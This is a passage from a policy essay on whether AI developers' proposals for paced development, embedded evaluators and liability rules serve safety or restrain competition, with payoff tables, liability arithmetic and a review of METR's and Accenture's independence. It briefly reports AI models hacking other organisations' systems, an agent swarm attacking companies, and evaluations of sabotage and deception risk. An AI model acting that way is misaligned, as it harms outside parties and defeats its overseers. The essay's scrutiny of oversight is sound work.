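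The economic objection is harder to dismiss, because Northgate's customers would wait 60 days whoever ordered the delay. The Civil Aeronautics Board showed that a public agency can restrict competition as effectively as a private cartel. But a law changes who decides. Legislators can hear from Cohere and customers, courts can review what the agency does, and voters can remove the politicians responsible. The law also covers companies that would have refused to join an agreement. Much of this advantage would disappear if Congress simply gave legal force to limits written by an industry body, as the National Recovery Administration did with its codes.

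Amodei argued in September that laws take time and that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in parallel, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The cartel charge is strongest before such laws pass, when the companies would be setting limits for themselves.

### Who would profit?

The American Conservative argues that pacing would let the leading developers cut their spending without fear of being overtaken. It notes that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue, though Anthropic was already profitable.

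The savings would depend on what the companies agreed to limit. Suppose Northgate starts a $1.4 billion pretraining run every 180 days, and an agreement stretches the interval to 240 days. Northgate would start about one and a half runs a year instead of two and save roughly $700 million, or 3.5% of its revenue. That is 70 times its assumed cost of complying with the state laws. But Northgate would save nothing if it used the same chips for other research, or had already committed to paying for them.

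A cap on total computation would be far more profitable. If a company's computing bill were about to quadruple from $10 billion to $40 billion, a cap that let the bill only double would save the company $20 billion. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested in September that companies might limit training computation, among other things. By November he preferred capability thresholds, which are less useful to a company that mainly wants to spend less.

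An agreement to slow down would probably not raise prices the way an ordinary cartel does, by having its members sell less. AI companies could still sell as much access to existing models as their chips allowed. Customers would lose mainly because better and cheaper models would arrive later. The companies would also have to keep the slowdown short or get others to join it, since the developers of open-weight models are close behind and would not be bound by the agreement.

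Investors have another reason to welcome less competition. AI Central notes that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has made large gains on its stake in Anthropic. A shareholder in several AI companies can benefit when those companies stop trying to outspend each other, whether or not they agreed to stop.

Embedded evaluators would make a slowdown easier to enforce. The American Conservative compares them to the published railway rates that let cartel members catch each other cheating. The comparison is fair, but an honest safety agreement also needs a way to catch cheating, so the evaluators are not evidence that the companies want a cartel.

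### Safeguards for the talks

Mondaq advises companies to define a joint project narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. A ban on discussing prices and customers would prevent the most familiar kind of collusion, but it would do little about an agreement on release dates, because companies would otherwise compete on those dates too.

A government official in the room could interrupt a discussion that strayed into business plans, but the official's presence would not make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity because they hadn't followed the specific procedure Congress had set for getting it.

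Published minutes would let smaller companies and customers see what the participants had agreed. The minutes would have to leave out attack instructions and details of unfixed flaws, so a company could try to hide commercial discussions in the missing passages. An official could check for this by reading the full version.

An expiry date would be especially useful for an agreement to slow down, because the companies argue that they need time to learn how to make a particular generation of models safe. If the agreement lapsed after 90 days, they would have to show what they had learned before they could renew it, and companies that had only wanted to save money would have little to show.

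## Could unilateral restraint and liability law replace the checks?

David Sacks centred his answer to the September essay on the point that a company can slow down on its own without an antitrust waiver, a new agency or outside evaluators. He argued that if Anthropic and OpenAI are frightened by their unreleased models, they can hold back, and that the threat of lawsuits already gives them a reason to. But a company that holds back may lose customers, so the lawsuits would have to threaten it with a larger loss.

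### Slowing down alone

Suppose Calder has grown as large as Northgate and sells equally good models. Each earns a profit of $4 billion a year if both develop new models at the same speed. If only one slows down, $2 billion of its profit moves to the other. Each company that races also makes an accident more likely, and after an accident both would lose customers and face emergency restrictions. This risk costs each company an average of $1 billion a year for every company that races.

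| Yearly profit in billions (Northgate, Calder) | Calder slows down | Calder races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Northgate slows down | $4, $4 | $1, $5 |
| Northgate races | $5, $1 | $2, $2 |

Northgate earns $1 billion more by racing, whatever Calder does, and the same is true of Calder. So both race and earn $2 billion each, although they would have earned $4 billion each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies in July.

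Northgate races because slowing down would lose it $2 billion to Calder and save only $1 billion in accident costs. If racing added $3 billion to its own accident costs, it would do better to slow down even if Calder didn't. So Sacks is right about a company that expects racing to add more to its own accident costs than it would lose to competitors by slowing down. But the table includes only the two companies' gains and losses. Northgate could believe that racing endangers millions of other people and still lose money by slowing down alone.

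For the same reason, the table can't show that a slowdown would be good for the public. Two companies that wanted to fix prices would face the same pattern, since each would prefer that they both charge more but could win customers by undercutting the other. The case for a joint slowdown depends on the danger to outsiders, which requires separate evidence.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express summarises, models such a race in more detail. The outcome depends on how far apart the two sides are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and whether the prize exists. Both sides may pause, both may race, or both may prefer a pause but fear that the other will cheat. The leader may also pause while the follower sprints to overtake it. The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei's essay assumes this last case, and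 notes that Amodei relies on export controls to stop the follower. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

### How much delay can a leader afford?

In the table, neither company has a lead. If Northgate were four months ahead and delayed its next model by six weeks, it would still have the better model afterwards. Suppose the delay lost it only $500 million in profit to Calder. If Calder raced, Northgate would then earn $2.5 billion by slowing down and $2 billion by racing, so it should slow down.

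Sacks describes the real market roughly this way, as a duopoly whose lead is growing. Amodei sees much smaller margins. According to the Associated Press, he says the American companies are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. By either account, a leader could delay for a few weeks without losing its lead, and Anthropic has accepted a six-week delay and a 14-day waiting period on its own. But in September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. No company has a lead that long, so Sacks's challenge holds only for short delays, not for the one Amodei thinks would help most.

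Real companies also make this choice repeatedly. Northgate could slow down for one model and speed up again if Calder didn't follow, which would give Calder a reason to cooperate. This works only if Calder can see what Northgate is doing. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the postponed training run, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from its 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could confirm such things to a competitor, but they are among the checks that Sacks wants to do without.

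In a post that Townhall reproduces, Sacks also told Amodei and Altman that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Such an agreement would not be unilateral restraint, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

A company can sometimes change its competitors' behaviour by example. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says that once a few have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. This is his own account. The method should work best for practices that are easy to adopt. Losing a few recruits might persuade a company to publish more about its tests, but probably not to accept a year's delay.

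Karpf doubts that any company will restrain itself when it matters, because its moral concerns and its interests conflict. He says Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Amodei gives a similar reason for wanting a law: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi).

### Paying in proportion to harm

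Liability could change the payoffs in the table. If racing exposed Northgate to an extra $1.5 billion a year in expected damages, slowing down would become its better choice, whatever Calder did. Nobody would have to limit how fast developers could move, and Northgate could still race if it found a way to do so safely.

Erick Erickson, in a Townhall column, prefers liability to audits for a different reason. He argues that a large company easily absorbs the fixed cost of an audit, whereas liability grows with what a product does and so would fall more heavily on Anthropic. He also complains that the September essay ignored product liability. The argument has strengths. A small company whose product harms nobody would pay no damages, lawmakers wouldn't need a compute threshold that might drift, and there would be no approval agency for an incumbent to influence. But the point about fixed costs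 is much weaker against a frontier-only rule, which already exempts the small companies the argument is meant to protect.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gives four considerations for deciding whether liability or regulation works better: whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether their victims will sue, who knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to run.

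A company can't lose more than it has, so liability deters it too little if it could cause harm greater than its assets. Suppose an AI developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 billion in damage. Extra safeguards would cost it $1 billion a year and halve that chance. They would save the public an average of $1.5 billion a year (0.5% of $300 billion), but they would save the developer only $500 million (0.5% of $100 billion), so it wouldn't buy them. If the disaster happened, its victims would recover at most a third of their losses.

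The $300 billion loss is in line with Amodei's estimate; he thinks the hijacking of the internet that he fears could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, which on paper is enough to pay for the loss five times over. But much of that value consists of expected future profits, which would shrink if Anthropic's own model had just caused a disaster. The $81 billion raised in the flotation would cover about a quarter of the loss. A pandemic started with a model's help could easily cost more than any AI company is worth.

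The problem is worse for small companies. If Fenwick were worth $5 billion, the same safeguards would save it only $25 million a year in damages. Liability may look gentler on challengers than an audit does partly because they would go bankrupt and leave their victims to bear most of the loss. Congress could require developers to carry insurance, but insurers would cap their payouts and would want to inspect the company first, which would be another form of outside checking.

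Victims often can't sue successfully even when a company has money. People whose computers were hijacked by a botnet would have to find out which model ran it, then prove that the developer's carelessness was to blame. If a criminal had used the model, the developer would blame the criminal. Many victims would have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If these obstacles blocked three-fifths of the claims, by value, in Northgate's disaster, the remaining claims would come to $120 billion, still more than Northgate could pay. If the same share failed after a smaller, $50 billion accident, Northgate would pay $20 billion and victims would bear the other $30 billion.

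Liability is also a poor response to a near miss. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei acknowledges, so a lawsuit over it could recover little. A regulator could treat the same attack as a warning and act. Sacks would reply that customers had already reacted, and he thinks this now makes it good business for both companies to give up some capability for reliability. That is plausible for risks that customers notice, but less so for a model that serves them well and also helps somebody else build a weapon.

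**Knowledge.** If a company understands a risk better than the authorities do, it makes sense to let the company choose its own precautions and pay for any harm. This consideration favours Sacks the most, because developers know far more about their models than any agency does, and an ignorant regulator could order useless tests while missing the real danger. But the government may know more about biological weapons and hostile states. Neither side knows some of the important facts, since even the researchers who build these models don't fully understand how they work. Testing can uncover some of these facts before an accident, while a lawsuit can uncover them only afterwards.

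Auditors have to be paid every year, whereas courts spend money only when somebody sues. At the assumed $10 million each, five frontier companies would spend $50 million a year on compliance. That would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of a $300 billion disaster by more than one in 6,000. The delays from the waiting period and a power to block models would cost far more, so the same calculation doesn't justify them.

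A companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that it is generally best to use both. Regulators lack the information to set exactly the right standard, and liability gives a weaker incentive to take care when those who cause harm may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. This argument does not support replacing the checks with lawsuits, or letting regulatory approval protect a company from lawsuits.

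### Where liability law stands in 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so people harmed by AI mostly depend on ordinary state law. They can claim that a developer failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or that its product was defective, though it isn't obvious that a chatbot legally counts as a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a case about a teenager's suicide. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a claim about a third party's cyberattack would raise harder questions about who caused the harm. Some plaintiffs have sued preemptively to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI, according to a headline in the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

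The most ambitious federal proposal, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, would make it much easier to sue AI developers. The lawyer Kaitlyn Stone describes the draft in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Developers would face claims for negligence, breach of warranty, and strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Contracts couldn't waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability.

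Liability can burden small companies too. The draft would treat a business that deploys and substantially modifies an AI product as a developer. If the business and the original developer both contributed to the harm, the victim could collect the full amount from either. A start-up that adapts an open-weight model might therefore face a ruinous claim, the kind of exposure Sacks fears from Anthropic's draft bill.

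In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that combined the two approaches. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators hadn't published the text, and much would depend on whether victims could sue a company that breached the duty.

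Preemption could weaken liability without explicitly granting anyone immunity. Most injury claims rest on state law, so a federal law that overrides state AI rules might also block lawsuits if its wording is broad enough. The Senate bill would override state AI laws, and a House draft from June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). At an event in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a similar clause in the Frontier AI Act because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He and another of the three panellists doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

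### Audits in exchange for protection

Sacks suspected the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. If he was right, the capture charge would be much stronger, because the companies would avoid large claims by paying only for an audit. Under Amodei's November outline, victims could still sue a company that obeyed the law. But unless the law forbade it, the company could show a jury its clean audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, so the checks might still help it in court.

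Others have proposed the exchange openly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary. A developer that met a "heightened standard of care" would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, but not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection laws. California's 2025 bill SB 813 proposed a similar arrangement. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, offered developers protection from some lawsuits if they published information about their models.

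Ball thinks an ordinary government regulator would adapt too slowly, while several private certifiers could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and compete on cost. He also shares the critics' concern that a fixed threshold for models eventually reaches smaller companies, so he would regulate frontier companies as a whole instead of setting such a threshold. Under his proposal, the government would oversee the certifiers, and there would be safeguards against them lowering their standards to attract customers.

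The protection would be worth most to the largest companies. Suppose that Northgate's and Fenwick's models each have a 1% yearly chance of causing the $300 billion loss, always through a customer's misuse. Protection from lawsuits over that loss would be worth up to $1 billion a year to Northgate, which has $100 billion to lose, but only up to $50 million to Fenwick. If meeting the higher standard cost $100 million a year, Northgate would join and Fenwick wouldn't. The incumbent would get protection worth up to ten times what it paid, while the company least able to compensate its victims would escape the checks.

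The public might still benefit, because a strict certifier could require the $1 billion safeguards that Northgate didn't buy despite its fear of lawsuits. A lax certifier would leave the public worse off, because it would remove the threat of lawsuits and put nothing in its place. Even with Ball's protection, a developer could still face a lawsuit if a swarm of its agents attacked other companies without instructions from a customer, as OpenAI's did.

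Karpf objects that companies can ignore a private monitor that has no government penalties behind it. Ball's certifiers would have some power, because a company that lost its certificate would presumably lose its protection too. But Fiefia raised the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their auditors, and the same problem applies to certifiers. At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure. Until they do, nobody would have a usable standard for comparing competing certifiers.

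Ball and the policy analyst Anton Leicht later backed another bargain, in which safety advocates would accept broad preemption in return for federal regulation of frontier AI. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* called this "a terrible idea" that the Senate was unlikely to pass, and said safety advocates could get federal rules while giving up much less. It favored overriding state law only on the frontier safety issues that the federal law covered. Private certification, though not the target of this criticism, raises the same question of how much legal protection companies should receive for accepting safety rules.

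Congress could bring Fenwick into Ball's scheme by making certification compulsory. It would then no longer need to reward joining with protection from lawsuits. Without that protection, the scheme would closely resemble the testing by licensed organisations that Amodei proposed in November.

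## Are the evaluators and advocates independent of the companies?

A law requiring outside checks would need evaluators that every developer could trust. Critics doubt that the current candidates qualify. They allege that these evaluators, and the groups campaigning for checks, share funders, staff and personal ties with Anthropic.

Critics dispute the evaluators' independence to different degrees. Sacks called METR "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. Hot Air described the outside auditors as legally separate from Anthropic, "but not functionally so". The Substack writer Kevin Bass went furthest, writing in a post on X that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll" and calling for a congressional investigation (Bass, 2026). In a small field, evaluators commonly share friends and donors with a company. Being paid or controlled by it would be much worse, and that accusation needs separate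 evidence.

### How an auditor loses independence

An auditor that the audited company pays may soften its findings to keep the contract. If the company also chooses the auditor, it can pick a lenient one, which gives other auditors a reason to be less strict. Individual auditors may hope for a job at the company. Even an evaluator that takes no money needs access to the company's systems, and may worry about losing that access after a harsh report.

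*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), by Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators, combines several conflicts of interest in an invented example. A company founder gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father may also invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers the founder a job at four times his salary.

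The best evidence on the effects of letting companies choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to submit audits by outside firms, which the plants chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with 473 of these plants. They left 240 under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

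Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants also polluted less, presumably because their operators expected the regulator to see the real figures. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the difference.

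The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from central payment. AI evaluators also have a harder job. A second team can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its makers. Repeat checks would therefore work better for tests of what a model can do than for overall judgments about risk.

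### What the critics allege

| Claim | Made by | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Bass | Wrong on METR's account, though it gets free use of AI models |
| An Anthropic investor's giving reaches METR | Bass, Sacks | Largely confirmed for Jaan Tallinn; unverified for Dustin Moskovitz |
| Open Philanthropy funds METR | The American Conservative | Unverified |
| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first big funding round | Townhall | Wrong; Tallinn led it |
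| Open Philanthropy's co-founder is married to Anthropic's president | The American Conservative | Confirmed |
| Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion | The American Conservative | Wrong as stated; Anthropic does pay Accenture |
| Jacob Coxon had help publicising his resignation | Wilcox | Confirmed in part |
| The resignation was part of a campaign for regulatory capture | Townhall | Unverified |

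### Who pays for METR?

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Bass doesn't identify any payment from Anthropic that would contradict this. But METR acknowledges "significant free tokens", meaning that companies let it use their models without charge. This is valuable to METR, which would otherwise have to pay for that use or do less testing.

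METR's ban on donations covers employees of AI companies but not their investors, and METR has taken money linked to at least two early investors in Anthropic. Its list of supporters includes donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly directs the giving of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and donations from Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded. When Anthropic announced its $124 million Series A round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Schmidt and Moskovitz among the others. METR doesn't publish the amounts it received from its listed supporters, so outsiders can't tell whether it could easily manage without this money.

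Bass claims that Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion into his foundation, Good Ventures, that the foundation supports METR's funders, and that METR therefore depends on Anthropic's survival. The first claim is partly right. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify Bass's claims, but it quotes Moskovitz as saying that his Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit.

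The value of the donated stake is less certain. According to Protos, Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion in May. That makes it worth at most about $7.7 billion, but Bass presented this maximum as a minimum. At the flotation's $1.5 trillion valuation, the maximum would be $12 billion. Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't settle the value, because it groups private investments together and doesn't name Anthropic.

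The last step, from the foundation to METR, is the weakest. METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which advised Moskovitz on his giving. That doesn't rule out a grant from either, because the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose donors METR doesn't name. One of these funds, the Audacious Project, gave METR its first large institutional grant in 2024. But METR's donors also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, none of which depends on Anthropic to survive.

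Losing some donors could still hurt METR. Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, and doubles this to estimate $142 million a year. That assumes METR will raise as much in the next six months, and donors may have promised the money over several years.

Coefficient Giving's support is much easier to confirm for Epoch AI, whose measurements are used in many arguments about how far ahead the leading companies are. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026, which brings the total since March 2025 to at least $34.6 million. A donor whose foundation owns Anthropic shares is therefore an important funder of research on Anthropic's industry. Epoch AI publishes the grants, and they don't show that he influenced any result.

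### Housemates and former colleagues

The personal ties are better documented than most of the financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeats a New York Post report that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had been Dario Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. METR did start at the Center, but the claim that the two men lived together rests on the Post's reporting. Hot Air suggests that the evaluators and the people they evaluate have probably shared beds, but offers no evidence about anyone at METR.

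METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure with approval but thinks it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. By that standard, SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

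People also move between the two organisations. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Such moves could make METR friendlier to Anthropic, but a former insider also knows where to look for problems. Benton doesn't seem to have joined METR to reassure the public. After leaving Anthropic, he wrote that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than people and that "we may not survive this".

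METR is one of twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds similar overlaps among the other members. METR's former chief operating officer, who is on its board, was a founding adviser to another member, Transluce. The head of a third, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which supports METR through one of its pooled funds. These links involve OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so they suggest a close-knit field more than a network that one company controls.

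According to Bak-Coleman, the forum's independence standard has gaps where this field most needs rules. It does not cover recent employment or pending job offers, is lenient about friends and family, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also does not address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Accountants face stricter limits. In the United States, an accounting firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. The forum could adopt a similar waiting period without an act of Congress.

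### The Accenture contract

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that it had chosen the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such evaluations. The American Conservative misreports this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion over five years.

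Anthropic does pay for the work, though, and hasn't published the price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic as saying that, in the long term, funding "should come from pooled or government sources".

A bigger problem is that Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025, the two set up a joint business group, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found that Claude was dangerous, the finding would damage a product that Accenture, its parent company, sells to clients.

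On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what would make an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". They wrote that an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies and shouldn't accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture fails the first condition, but nothing public suggests that it fails the second.

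Accenture is too large to depend on this contract. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of it. A small nonprofit would find it much harder to lose a client of that size. The deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. But those developers could reasonably refuse to admit a company that sells Claude.

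### The Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". His post got more than 100 million views, and Amodei's essay came out four days later. Townhall's column treats the resignation as part of an orchestrated campaign. It notes that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted, that he had received a Good Ventures scholarship in 2022, and that the first three accounts to promote his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through Tallinn's fund. Wilcox adds that a communications firm, DEY, was seeking interviews for him the next day.

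Coxon clearly planned some of the publicity for his resignation. A newspaper published an exclusive about it before he announced it, so someone must have told the paper. Coxon told the Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message. The Hindustan Times confirms that some of their groups have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through charity and whose members often worry about AI.

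But planned publicity doesn't show that Anthropic planned it. Wilcox himself says DEY has worked with people associated with MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. That would end Anthropic's plans, whereas Amodei wants to continue more slowly. Townhall also mentions a report that Anthropic's stock-market filing would list public backlash against AI as a risk, and Coxon's post was bound to increase that backlash.

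Coxon had little to gain from Anthropic's success. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if governments acted on his warning. He also said he had never personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, so his post is poor evidence of misconduct there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and said the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

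Townhall reports that 76% of a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted the message were foreign. Coxon is British and most X users live outside the United States, so the figure means little without the same percentage for other viral posts about AI.

Critics claim more broadly that Anthropic's owners fund the movement demanding regulation. Moskovitz does help fund many safety groups and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms. But groups in this movement often oppose Anthropic. This autumn Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, published a list of complaints about the company, including one about its draft federal bill. According to thezvi, Amodei replied at length and accepted that some of the items were mistakes.

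### Has METR criticised Anthropic?

In October 2025, before the present dispute, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. More recently, according to thezvi, METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. The criticism suggests some independence, since a captured evaluator would have little reason to attack the method, but the conclusion was still favorable to Anthropic.

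This record is moderately good evidence of honesty. A finding that forced Anthropic to cancel a product launch would be a stronger test, but METR has no power to block a launch. Anthropic's redactions also limit what readers can learn from METR's work.

Access has improved. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that deeper access let it state an upper limit on risk without the caveats in its earlier reports. In September it began an eight-week investigation, which it could extend, into four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked other organisations' systems, The Blaze reports. By 15 October, Anthropic had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and it promises in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. But METR got all of this access by invitation. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke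 any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few people for the job. METR's website lists at least 25 technical staff, some of whom also do their own research.

Replacing METR with people from outside the field would be difficult. Its founder, Beth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model. METR therefore has to hire people who could otherwise work at a frontier company, and compete with those companies on pay. Hot Air says almost the same thing as an accusation, that nobody outside the frontier companies and the safety movement has the expertise. If that is true, the shortage of experts explains most of the shared staff and friendships without any scheme by Anthropic. Removing everybody with a conflict of interest would also leave very few people who could do the work.

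Apollo Research, another evaluator, disagrees with METR about payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argues that evaluators should be able to charge for their work, with conflict-of-interest rules, as in older industries, because paid work would let more organisations enter the field and make them less dependent on a few donors. In Gujarat, however, payment by the audited company was associated with false reports, so the important question is who passes the company's money to the evaluator.

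### Who should appoint the evaluator?

The present arrangements mostly leave that to the companies.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's donors | Either of them |
| White House Accord | The company | Probably the company | The company, since nobody can enforce the accord |
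| Illinois law (from 2028) | The company | The company | The company, but it needs another auditor |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Not the audited plant |

Accenture's position is most like that of the auditors under Gujarat's old system. METR avoids the payment problem but still depends on Anthropic's invitation. Unlike the accord, the Illinois law prevents a company from going without an auditor, but the company could still look for a lenient one. Anthropic's June proposal would have limited this through a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

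A government institute doesn't need a company's fees, and the law can give it access that the company can't withdraw. But it would depend on politicians. A president who opposes a slowdown could replace its director or cut its budget. Its staff could also still hope for jobs in the industry. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, now works for Anthropic. Governments also rely on the same experts. Britain's AI Security Institute is among METR's donors, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help.

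Congress could copy the Gujarat system more closely. Suppose the five frontier developers each paid $20 million a year into a fund, and an agency used the $100 million to pay licensed evaluators, whom it assigned by lot. Anthropic could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. But if only three organisations were qualified, METR would be drawn for Anthropic a third of the time, and for a competitor in most of the other draws. Its staff's friendships could make it too gentle with Anthropic or too harsh with a competitor.

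Giving each company two evaluators with different loyalties would help with both problems, especially if the evaluators published separately. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and has begun talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have its own conflicts of interest, because Nvidia, which often opposes Amodei, is buying it. But those conflicts are different enough from METR's that a finding both evaluators supported would be hard to dismiss as a favour to Anthropic.

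## What have the companies lobbied for, and what does it show about motive?

A company that wants to keep competitors out should lobby for strict rules that also reach challengers, with low thresholds and no exemption for small firms. One that wants to escape regulation should instead lobby for weaker duties, exemptions that cover itself, and preemption, in which a mild federal law replaces stricter state laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta have mostly lobbied to escape regulation. Anthropic has more often supported the rules, but a draft bill it had sent to Congress, which leaked in October 2026, would have weakened some of them.

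### Five proposals and four companies

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
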